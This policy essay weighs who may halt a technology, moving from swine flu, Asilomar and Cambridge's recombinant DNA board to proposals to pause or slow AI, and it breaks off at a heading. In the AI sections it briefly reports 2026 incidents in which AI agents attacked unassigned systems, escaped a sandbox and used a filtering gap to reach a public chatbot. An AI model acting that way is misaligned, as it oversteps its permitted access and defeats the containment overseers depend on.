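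Swine flu shows what officials can lose by hiding their doubts. The White House's budget staff had asked how likely an epidemic was and whether scientists agreed about the vaccine, but the public saw a president surrounded by famous scientists who had voted unanimously to go ahead. Hansen and Tickner conclude that officials should not suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. If Ford had said that an epidemic was possible but unlikely, and named a date for deciding whether to continue, officials could have stopped in October without admitting to a blunder. The biologists who called for the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA admitted their uncertainty and asked for an early review, so they could later support looser rules without contradicting themselves.

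A warning that admits uncertainty persuades fewer people to act. David Cameron was more candid about Syria in 2013 than the British government had been about Iraq in 2003, and he lost the vote on military action. The earlier government's overstatement had damaged trust, and his candour could not repair it in a single debate. Officials in a hurry will always be tempted to sound certain, because it helps them immediately and someone else may have to deal with the loss of trust.

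Candour is also not enough when the precaution itself injures people. In January 1976, before the outbreak at Fort Dix, the CDC proposed a law to compensate anyone harmed by a vaccine the government recommended. According to Sencer and Millar, the Surgeon General's office returned the proposal with the handwritten note "This is not a problem."

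## Who has the authority to stop a technology

People can believe a warning and still deny that whoever gave it has the right to stop the work. Those who lose from a restriction may accept it because they think the right people decided, such as an elected council or the leading experts. They may also accept it because the procedure was fair, with decision-makers who heard both sides, gave reasons and had nothing to gain, or because the result was good. Political scientists call these three grounds input, throughput and output legitimacy. A driver who dislikes a new speed limit might accept it on all three if the council set it, residents could object beforehand and accidents then fell.

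A speculative threat weakens each ground for authority. Leaving the decision to experts doesn't settle much when they disagree. *Dealing With Experts*, a 1977 Science for the People article by activist critics of recombinant DNA research, noted that visible disagreement among scientists was feeding public doubt. A hearing is less fair if the public can't check the claims. Residents can count road accidents, but they can't find out for themselves whether weakened bacteria would survive in a human gut. And if a restriction prevents an epidemic, nobody can see that it did. A body that restricts a technology over a speculative threat therefore has to rely mostly on who it is and how it decided.

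### What Asilomar left out

Critics have faulted the scientists who ended the moratorium on recombinant DNA at Asilomar in 1975. Paul Berg settled the invitation list himself, and the sixteen journalists present had to agree to publish nothing until the meeting was over, according to Fredrickson. On the third morning, participants received an open letter from the activist group Science for the People. Its signatories, some of them molecular biologists, wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. Senator Edward Kennedy later complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

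Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argue in *CRISPR Democracy* (*Issues in Science and Technology*) that by treating the problem as one of germs escaping from laboratories, the scientists reduced a political question to the part that only they could answer, so everyone else had to defer to them. The organisers kept biological weapons and ethics off the agenda. Participants barely touched on ecology and did not discuss patents or what engineered crops might mean for farmers. Susan Wright, a historian of science, also criticises the narrow focus on laboratory safety. Her *Molecular Politics* treats the making of the American and British rules as a struggle for control involving companies as well as scientists.

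Jasanoff and her colleagues see the later fight over GM crops as the public reopening a debate that Asilomar had closed. This explanation is only partly convincing, because Europeans had just lived through several food scares, which a broader discussion in California more than 20 years earlier would not have prevented.

The organisers say they chose the narrow question on purpose. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) explain that there was too little time for ethics and law, and that the applications were too speculative and distant to consider. Berg later attributed the meeting's success to its focus on plausible risks that technical experts could address, according to Blue and Hogan (2024) in *Getting democracy wrong*. The point about time is strong, because the participants barely managed to agree on containment in three and a half days. If they had also tried to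 settle the ethics of genetic engineering, they would probably have agreed on nothing.

The other reason is weaker, because the epidemic they spent the meeting discussing was speculative too. Commercial interest was also already present. Stanford had applied for a patent on Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer's method in November 1974, three months before the meeting, and the participants included scientists from Merck, General Electric and the drug company G.D. Searle. Their failure to discuss weapons is easier to excuse. The Soviet Union was secretly building a large biological weapons programme at the time, but the molecular biologists at the meeting could hardly have uncovered it. They could have discussed who stood to make money from the research, which affected how far the public should trust their judgement.

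Alexander Capron, a law professor at the meeting, made a more useful distinction. In a remark quoted in *Asilomar Returns*, he told the scientists that they were not competent to weigh the risks of experiments against the benefits, because "that is a social decision". Biologists can estimate how likely a bacterium is to escape, but their expertise doesn't qualify them to decide how much risk their neighbours should put up with. The meeting's narrow agenda would have been easier to defend if another body had taken up the questions it left out before the NIH adopted the scientists' recommendations as interim rules.

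Defenders of Asilomar can point out that the research did no known harm and that the rules loosened as evidence came in. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, replies that self-regulation won the public's acquiescence for a while but bred distrust in the long run. It is hard to say how much of that distrust goes back to Asilomar, since biotechnology companies have given people many other reasons for it.

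### The Cambridge review board

Cambridge tried a different way of deciding. Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory, the second-highest level of containment, and on 8 June 1976 a local weekly ran a cover story, "Biohazards at Harvard". Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a public hearing. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that it opened with high school students singing "This Land Is Your Land", and Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* describes a protester's sign that read "No recombination without representation!"

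The hearing took place on 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines. At a second hearing, on 7 July, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" halt. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the halt covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, so less dangerous work could continue. The council also voted to set up a review board.

James Sullivan, the city manager, had to choose its members and explained his reasoning in a memo to the council (City of Cambridge (1976)). Some people wanted supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens, but Sullivan thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted scientists, but the dispute had started among scientists, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who hadn't already made up their minds. He appointed residents instead, including a nun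 from a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a nurse, a former mayor and an infectious disease doctor. None had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day.

The board met twice a week for four months and worked like a jury. It could hire consultants and ask the universities for laboratory plans and safety reports. Its members visited laboratories, heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, and deliberated for another 25 hours. Cambridge Day reports that the scientists who favoured the research had more polished arguments as well as better data. Polished arguments can mislead a jury, but the members seem to have judged well, since the Falmouth workshop supported them six months later.

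The board unanimously recommended letting P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. The council wrote them into law on 7 February 1977, by 9 votes to 0. City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) contains the main ones:

- Every P3 experiment had to use the weakened EK2 bacteria.
- Institutions had to train their staff, test the new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to check whether bacteria were living in workers' intestines.
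- Each institution's safety committee had to include laboratory technicians and at least one outside member whom the city's health board approved.
- A new city committee would review proposals and inspect laboratories. Violators faced fines of $200 a day, and the city could close the laboratory.
- Experiments that needed more than P3 and EK2 could not take place in Cambridge at all.

The law covered everyone in the city, including companies, which the NIH guidelines left out, as The Press' *One city’s concern* (1977) points out.

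George Wald and Matthew Meselson, prominent Harvard biologists on opposite sides, both praised the board. In Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, Wald, who opposed the research, says the board educated itself and showed sober judgement. Meselson, who supported it, had only one reservation, that the rules for P3 work were strict enough for P4. The board's members had no stake in the outcome and had listened to both camps for months, so neither camp could easily call the process rigged. The terms also helped, because scientists could do most of their experiments and opponents got an inspector they hadn't had before. The delay mattered little to Harvard, whose new laboratories weren't due to open until May or June, though MIT had some ready and had to wait.

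After his proposal for a total ban failed, Vellucci voted for the ordinance but filed an affidavit recording his opposition, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*. At the same meeting, councillor Barbara Ackermann pointed out the weakness of any local rule. If scientists couldn't do the work in their laboratories, she said, they would do it in their basements in Belmont, a nearby town.

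Letting citizens decide did not widen the question either. Sullivan had asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health within the city, which is close to what the scientists at Asilomar had asked themselves. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, told the Crimson that the debate completely ignored deliberate misuse. Writing a board's instructions can narrow its decision as effectively as choosing its members.

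The Cambridge ordinance could have become entrenched, because researchers still needed the city committee's approval if the NIH moved an experiment to a lower level of containment. But the council later revised the law. The 1993 version defines the NIH guidelines to include any later amendments, so the city's basic rules change when the NIH changes its guidelines (City of Cambridge, *Recombinant DNA Technology*, 2022).

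### The 2025 anniversary meeting

The organisers of a February 2025 meeting at Asilomar tried to correct the faults of the original conference. About 300 people from 25 countries attended, including ethicists, artists, government officials and representatives of Indigenous organisations. The agenda this time included biological weapons and AI, as the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* describes.

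Participants in the 2025 Asilomar meeting produced 27 nonbinding "entreaties". An entreaty needed the names of only 30 participants to be published, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, so nine-tenths of the meeting might not have supported it. Making Science Public's blog post *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) argues that this was a step back. The scientists of 1975 promised to restrain themselves, and the NIH could turn their promise into rules, whereas those who signed the entreaties asked others to act and made no commitments of their own.

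The wider range of participants may not explain the contrast. In 1975 the participants had a moratorium to end and a funder waiting for rules, whereas nobody in 2025 had to decide anything by the last morning. The Cambridge board shows that outsiders can reach a firm decision if they have a definite question and a council waiting for the answer.

The broader invitations didn't satisfy everyone either. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports that, during the meeting, campaign groups and some academics issued a statement disputing its democratic legitimacy. A participant writing for ISAAA AfriCenter was one of only a few Africans there.

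In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, drew up principles for AI at an invitation-only conference at Asilomar. In 2023 it called for a six-month pause so that laboratories and experts could write safety protocols. Blue and Hogan object that this repeats the old fault of letting the people who build a technology set the terms for everyone else. The same objection applies when company leaders propose to decide how fast AI should develop.

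### People outside the room

Many philosophers think that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have some say in it. This principle is hard to apply to a speculative threat, because who is affected depends on whether the danger is real.

People who would be exposed to the danger have the most obvious claim to this authority. A statement printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) argued that the public had to decide whether to proceed because it ran the main risks. Laboratory technicians would have been the first exposed to any escaped germ, which is a good reason for the seats they got in Cambridge. But while exposure gives people a right to be heard and protected, it doesn't give them a right to veto the technology.

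Patients waiting for a treatment have as much at stake, but they often don't know it. Nobody on the Cambridge board represented them, which was reasonable in 1976, when no treatment was close. Leaving them out would be much harder to defend once a drug was in trials and the patients could be identified. Jasanoff and her colleagues add that patients gain only if they can afford the result, and that insulin was still too expensive for some Americans 35 years after Genentech first made it in bacteria. Officials should therefore give less weight to promised cures that few people will be able to buy, but they should still let patients speak.

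Nobody from the developing world attended Asilomar in 1975, although poorer countries later had a great deal at stake in GM crops. The ozone treaty offers a better model because, under a 1990 amendment, a vote to tighten its schedules needs separate majorities of poorer and richer countries. Having a say in the decision is worth more to poorer countries than a few extra invitations to a conference.

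Supporters and opponents of restricting a technology both claim to speak for future people, who can't take part in the decision. Future people might inherit the damage the technology does, or go without the knowledge it would have produced. Wales has a commissioner who reviews public bodies' decisions on behalf of future generations but can only make recommendations. A government can still leave later people as free as possible to change its decision, whether it allowed the technology or restricted it.

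### Acting in an emergency

Getting people's consent before stopping a technology takes time. Firefighters don't ask permission before breaking down the door of a burning house, and the owner would be foolish to want them to. Someone who thinks a technology could kill millions may feel the same way about waiting for consent.

The comparison leaves out how soon the harm might come. Suppose a line of research has a 5% chance of causing a disaster in the next ten years, with the risk spread evenly over that time. The chance of a disaster during a four-month inquiry like Cambridge's is only about 0.17%. Most speculative threats, even terrible ones, leave time for a hearing, but there isn't time if someone plans to release an organism next week.

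An emergency can justify postponing a full debate but rarely skipping it, because officials can stop the work first and hold the inquiry while it is stopped. The Cambridge council did this by a public vote 29 days after the newspaper story.

It also matters who declares the emergency. People can see a fire for themselves, but when a threat is speculative they may have only the word of the official who wants the power. The usual safeguards are a stated end to the emergency powers, independent review and a right of appeal. South Africa's constitution has all three. A state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority and later ones need 60%. Courts can strike down the declaration or anything done under it.

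An end date does little to limit a power if its holder can renew it alone. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council had to vote for each extension of the halt on some recombinant DNA research. In January 1977 Mayor Vellucci asked for another 90 days and got 30, and the halt ended after seven months.

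Officials who write a restriction in a hurry are likely to get its scope wrong, and appeals can correct such mistakes. A quick, independent appeal might have allowed some of the tuberculosis and antibody projects that the NIH suspended in 2025 to resume, without weakening the restriction on dangerous work. But unless reviewers can see the evidence for the threat, they can do little more than take the officials' word for it.

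Each of these limits has a drawback. An expiry date makes supporters of a restriction win the argument again, and they may lose it while the danger is still there. Under South Africa's rule, just over 40% of the assembly can end a state of emergency even if every other member thinks the emergency is real.

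## What the proposals to pause or slow AI would stop

Proposals to restrain AI range from a two-week wait at one company to a treaty that could last for decades. Most supporters fear that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than they are. Nobody has seen that happen, but the threat became less speculative in 2026, when AI agents attacked computer systems they had not been told to attack.

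In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), but the laboratories carried on, and today's leading models are far more capable than GPT-4. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks a pause made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares looking for dangerous behaviour in those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are much more informative, and that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the danger.

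### A ban until superintelligence is safe

In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, signed the statement. The institute's own polling found that 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe.

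Nobody knows which training run would produce superintelligence, so a working ban has to set its limit somewhere short of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets limits based on the number of calculations a training run takes, measured in FLOP. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. It would also ban research on better training methods, which would let developers get more capability out of a permitted run. People could keep using existing models.

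The upper limit is low. Developers had already used about four times that much computation to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and five times that much to train a model that OpenAI gave away. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

The United States and China would run the treaty through a small council and press other countries to join. It would stay in force until developers could build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues say could take decades. They admit that it would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, burdening industry, and creating some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also accept that governments aren't yet willing to sign it.

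The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a later pause called Plan A. Under its timetable, as summarised in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Because this pause would start when AI is much more capable than under MIRI's proposal, people would enjoy more of AI's benefits and researchers would have stronger models to study. But a country that cheated would start much closer to superintelligence.

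For quicker action, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest four options for the American government alone:

- **A temporary pause:** companies could spend all their computing power on serving customers, and none on improving models.
- **Minimum shares:** companies would have to spend perhaps 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety research that they publish.
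- **An age limit:** companies could automate their research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- **A risk limit:** outside assessors would estimate each company's danger, and the government would cap it at, for example, a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month.

Lifland and colleagues think the risk limit is the best system if officials run it well, but also the easiest to abuse or bungle. A risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% a year, so even this system could be very dangerous if it lasted long.

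### A pause by one company

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving describes a pause that a leading company could begin without government action. The company would announce that it had stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps also its smaller experiments on making models more capable. It would write its own definition of the pause, which is much easier than negotiating one with competitors, and would move staff to safety research and products. If the pause didn't persuade others to stop, the company would resume training.

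OpenAI has already stopped training twice, though for narrower reasons. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026) describes a two-week pause that covered only some reinforcement learning, in which models improve by practising tasks. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates this first halt to July, after a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face.

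The second pause came after an agent found a gap in its sandbox's filtering on 20 September and used it to reach a public chatbot. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models and halted any use of them that involved tools. ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for developers kept running. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had added enough safeguards. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

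Both pauses responded to something OpenAI had observed, so they were only partly early action. They were also easy to end, because OpenAI set the condition for ending them and judged for itself when it had been met. That protects against a pause becoming entrenched, but it gives outsiders little assurance that the problem is fixed.

### Slower progress without a pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. A week later, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a verifiable global freeze that included China. Such a freeze would still delay the benefits, so Amodei seems to regard the race with China as the main obstacle to a pause.

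In September, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, having democracies agree on limits to the pace of AI, and then seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. In November he outlined American legislation. Its most specific measure would slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. A company that finished a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the government would also block companies from training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

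Amodei wants states to be free to pass laws stricter than the federal rules, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him on this with approval. This protects people if the federal rules are too weak. But if the rules turn out to be too strict, federal officials could relax only their own, and companies would still have to persuade each stricter state to relax its laws.

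In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the AI Futures Project (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up throughout AI's rapid advance. The later milestone probably moves further because the company waits again after each new model.

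These figures come from a computer model, and each is the middle of a very wide range. Nobody can check them against experience, because AI has never fully automated its own research. The estimate for the longer wait also rests on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The comparison between measures is probably more reliable than any single figure, since the same errors affect all the figures.

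In November 2026 Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks so that it could improve the model's alignment and the security around it. No incident had prompted this. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates from his model that it puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Both can be right. Six weeks may matter a great deal to Anthropic's place in the race but barely change when someone builds a dangerous model, because the rest of the company's research continues.

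### How each measure would end

| Measure | What it stops | Who must comply | What triggers it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | Nothing further | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
| MIRI's treaty | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research towards superintelligence | Member countries, led by the US and China | The treaty taking effect | A safe way to build superintelligence, perhaps after decades |
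| Plan A | Progress beyond the best human experts | The US and China | AI reaching that level, in 2035 | A restart in 2040 |
| Irving's pause | One company's frontier training | That company | Its own decision | Rivals failing to follow |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later ones | US frontier companies | A much more capable model | 60–90 days, unless an agency extends it |
| Capability thresholds | Training or release of a model | US frontier companies | Capability outrunning safety | Matching improvements in safety and security |
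| OpenAI's second pause | Training, evaluation and tool use of its newest models | OpenAI | An agent's escape | OpenAI's confidence in new safeguards |
| Anthropic's delay | Pretraining of its next model | Anthropic | A decision to raise its standards | Better alignment and security, after at least six weeks |

All of these measures include a condition for ending them, but outsiders could easily check only a few of these conditions. Anyone can tell when 90 days have passed or whether a rival is still training. Plan A has a date, although governments that still felt unsafe in 2040 could postpone it. Under the capability thresholds, someone must decide how much safety is enough for a given model, and Lifland expects disputes over this because the science of assessing AI risk is immature.

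The 2025 statement and the treaty have the weakest exit criteria. Both require a scientific consensus, which is easier to reach than the proof of harmlessness that seven European governments demanded for GM crops, since scientists often agree while some doubt remains. But neither document specifies how many experts would have to agree. The treaty has the advantage that its members could change the limits without negotiating a new treaty, and its council is small to make this easier.

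In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, explains why proposals tend to be vague here. He distinguishes halting progress from approving the next step. Countries can verify a halt by monitoring chips. To approve a new model together, they might have to show each other their algorithms, which rivals don't want to do. Supporters could arrange the halt first and work out an approval process later, but they would need that process soon if the halt started to fail.

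### Whether rivals would catch up

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In Gan's model, a rival that starts six months behind takes 12 months to catch up, because it initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries and has fewer of them left to draw on as the gap closes. Both periods are shorter than the many years of slower progress that Lifland thinks are necessary to make the risk very small.

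American companies are even closer to one another. Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety*, an essay sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, that companies can monitor carefully and accept delays only while they are ahead. If the leaders paused, others would catch up, and all of them would take more risks.

Lifland and colleagues reply that American restraint would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer algorithms to steal. Gan's figures support this, but they also show that when a rival keeps racing, an age limit on research models or a monthly risk limit makes the leading country's own AI safer but raises the danger to the world. These rules slow the leader most towards the end, when the rival can match a very capable system. Minimum shares of computing power spread the delay more evenly. Amodei's waiting period works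 much like an age limit, so it would probably have the same effect.

Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, argue that a mutual pause can be in each country's own interest. A simplified version of their game shows when. Suppose two equally advanced countries each have an even chance of eventually winning if both pause. A country that races alone will win unless there is a catastrophe, and racing carries a 15% risk of one, which is the figure they use. Count a safe win as 1, a safe loss as 0 and a catastrophe as a loss of C. If its rival has paused, a country should pause too when

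0.5 > 0.85 − 0.15 × C

This is true if C is above about 2.3, and most people would set C far higher for human extinction. But a leader who thinks the risk is 1% would need C above 49. And if a country expects its rival to race, it does better to race as well, whatever C is, unless a second racer makes a catastrophe more likely. So even if both governments are frightened, each will pause only if it believes the other has paused.

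In September 2026, President Donald Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon).

### The dispute over stopping alone

In the autumn of 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander started an argument among people who already thought AI might kill everyone. His essay *Against SURA* criticises a position he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He says its supporters want worried companies and countries to stop even if nobody else does, and worried employees to resign.

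Alexander supports a mutual pause but thinks it probably won't happen. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, his imaginary supporter keeps proposing that America and China stop training new models together, while the opponent keeps attacking the idea of America stopping alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises Alexander's argument against stopping unilaterally. Alexander argues that if the race continues, much of humanity's chance of survival depends on the most careful companies being in front and employing people who worry about safety, and that a unilateral stop would remove those companies and people from the race.

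Mowshowitz accepts that a mutual pause may well fail and considers this Alexander's strongest point. He replies that someone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and that public resignations make a political agreement more likely. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), the programmer Vitalik Buterin objects to the fallback plan, in which the careful companies would race ahead, pause among themselves near the dangerous point, and release a safe AI just before others caught up. Buterin thinks this amounts to the ordinary nationalist case for racing, because everyone in a race believes they are the good side. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says that his first choice is a pause by all governments and his second is a pause among the most careful companies.

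Irving argues that Alexander attacked an unusually weak kind of unilateral pause. If a company keeps its staff and resumes when nobody follows, it risks only part of its lead. A company three months ahead could pause for six weeks and still be ahead. This answers the worry about losing the race well, but it depends on the company judging its rivals correctly. Irving himself points out that companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence about what others will do. A paused company that is losing customers will be tempted to decide early that nobody is following.

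Carlsmith wants governments to start building the means to pause or slow AI, and to decide later whether to use them. Safety research takes time, and he argues that opponents who admit humanity might need more of it, but refuse to prepare any way of getting it, are in effect planning to die in those cases. Anthropic asked for something similar in June 2026, while warning that unilateral slowdowns could backfire, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). Preparing to pause is much less burdensome than pausing, so even people who think the danger is remote could support it. But the preparation includes finding and tracking chips, so some of the burdens of enforcement would begin before any pause.

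### Work that moves elsewhere, and the monitoring to stop it

A pause agreed by two countries could also push the work to a third. Scher and colleagues expect the next closest country to catch up with a paused America and China within a couple of years, so they want sanctions, export controls on chips and, if necessary, action to disrupt forbidden projects. A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, so controls on chips could work better than controls on a bacterium or a seed.

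Work can also move from large data centres to small ones. Researchers who find better algorithms can build the same model with fewer chips, and Carlsmith notes that algorithms are much harder to monitor than hardware. Any chips left uncontrolled therefore become more dangerous over time.

The treaty's very intrusive rules are meant to close this gap. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000, so the rule would cover many university labs and ordinary businesses. Inspectors would have continuous access to larger sites. Governments would look for hidden chips using intelligence agencies, electricity records and whistleblowers, and would interview researchers to enforce the ban on certain research.

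Some of this resembles nuclear inspection, which states already accept. The research ban is harder to defend, because officials would have to judge ideas in a field where the same mathematics can serve safety work, medicine or a more capable model. Carlsmith also worries that international control would concentrate power in the few bodies that decide who may build AI. The treaty proposal argues in response that an uncontrolled race creates an even greater risk of tyranny. This may be true if superintelligence is close, but if it isn't, people would have accepted the surveillance for little benefit.

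Monitoring also has to work faster as a pause goes on. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months even while both countries comply, so each month a cheating country would need less time to reach the frozen frontier, and the other would have less time to respond. In the main example, the agreement stays worthwhile to both countries for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement fail from the start. Plan A's pause would last 60 months. The figures depend on assumed national interests, so they can't show that Plan A would fail, but they suggest that it needs much cheaper inspection or a limit on new chips.

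### A jump when the pause ends

Growth in the stock of chips during a pause creates another danger. A participant in the 2023 forum debate *AI pause will likely backfire* suggested that progress might partly catch up after the pause, so powerful AI would arrive later but people would have less time to deal with the most dangerous stage.

Gan considers a five-year pause during which computing power doubles every six months, leaving companies with about 1,000 times as much at the end. Gan assumes that research speeds up only with the square root of computing power, so once the pause ended, capabilities would advance about 32 times as fast as when it began.

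The main reply is that safety researchers would have kept working during the pause. In the same model, a year of their work at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. That figure is a guess, and the reply fails if researchers can't learn much from frozen AI models. Governments could also raise the permitted size of training runs in steps, so that companies couldn't use all their new chips at once. This would work only if the controls outlasted the pause, as people who fear a permanent pause expect them to.

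### Whether a pause would ever end

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause on AI would probably become permanent. Recent progress has depended on a huge flow of investment, and investors are easily frightened. If they left, chips would improve only at their usual slower pace, and nobody might raise the money to start again. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

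This argument is hard to combine with the fear of a jump, because the two outcomes can't both happen in full. If investors leave, companies won't have 1,000 times as many chips when the pause ends, and companies that do have the chips will be eager to restart. Losing investment would also only slow progress, because someone could still build the same systems later with cheaper chips.

Investors have so far tolerated short delays. In November 2026, after OpenAI's two pauses and Amodei's first call for slower progress, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. But buyers may have assumed that no serious slowdown would happen, so the offering is weak evidence of how they would respond to a five-year stop.

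Katja Grace, who wrote the 2015 case study of Asilomar, thinks the risk that AI development would never restart after a pause is low. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Grace compares people who fear this to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, later generations won't forget about it.

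Grace is probably right that people wouldn't give up AI forever, but a restriction can do a great deal of harm without being permanent, as the decades of limits on GM crops in Europe show. Controls on AI could last similarly long. If America and China both had to agree to a restart, the country that expected to fall behind afterwards would have a reason to refuse. People who still had their existing chatbots would probably leave most of the lobbying for a restart to the companies.

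How much the risk of a permanent pause matters depends on what someone thinks is at stake. In the worked example, a 10% risk ruled out pausing when the possible harm was 300, but not when it was 3,000. Grace thinks the harm from stopping too much is tiny compared with the harm from stopping too little. wolajacy believes that everyone will die anyway without superintelligence, so the two could disagree about whether to stop even if they agreed on the odds of a restart.

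## What delaying AI would cost people alive today

wolajacy's claim that everyone will die without superintelligence is also the starting point for the most detailed argument against a long pause. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that everyone now alive will follow within decades. He thinks a safe superintelligence could speed up medical research so much that doctors could cure nearly every disease and make old people young and healthy again. If so, every year of delay means tens of millions of deaths that people could have avoided.

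Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die in surgery but will die soon without it. Some critics of AI development compare it to Russian roulette instead, but he objects that someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas nobody is safe now.

The argument assumes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which gives moral weight to people who already exist and none to anyone who might be born later.

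### The 97% result

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that after a safe launch, everyone's chance of dying in a given year would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, or about 0.07%. If it stayed there, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching now gives people more years on average than never launching if

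(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

Replying to a reader in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says it would be highly misleading to read the result as meaning that a 97% risk is acceptable. The calculation shows only what would raise average life expectancy under its assumptions, and people also care about other things. He points out, for example, that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately.

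The result depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years, which he says he picked "somewhat arbitrarily". If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall from 97% to 33%. The result also depends on valuing the distant future as much as the present. For someone who values each year 3% less than the one before, the limit is about 44%.

### How long to wait

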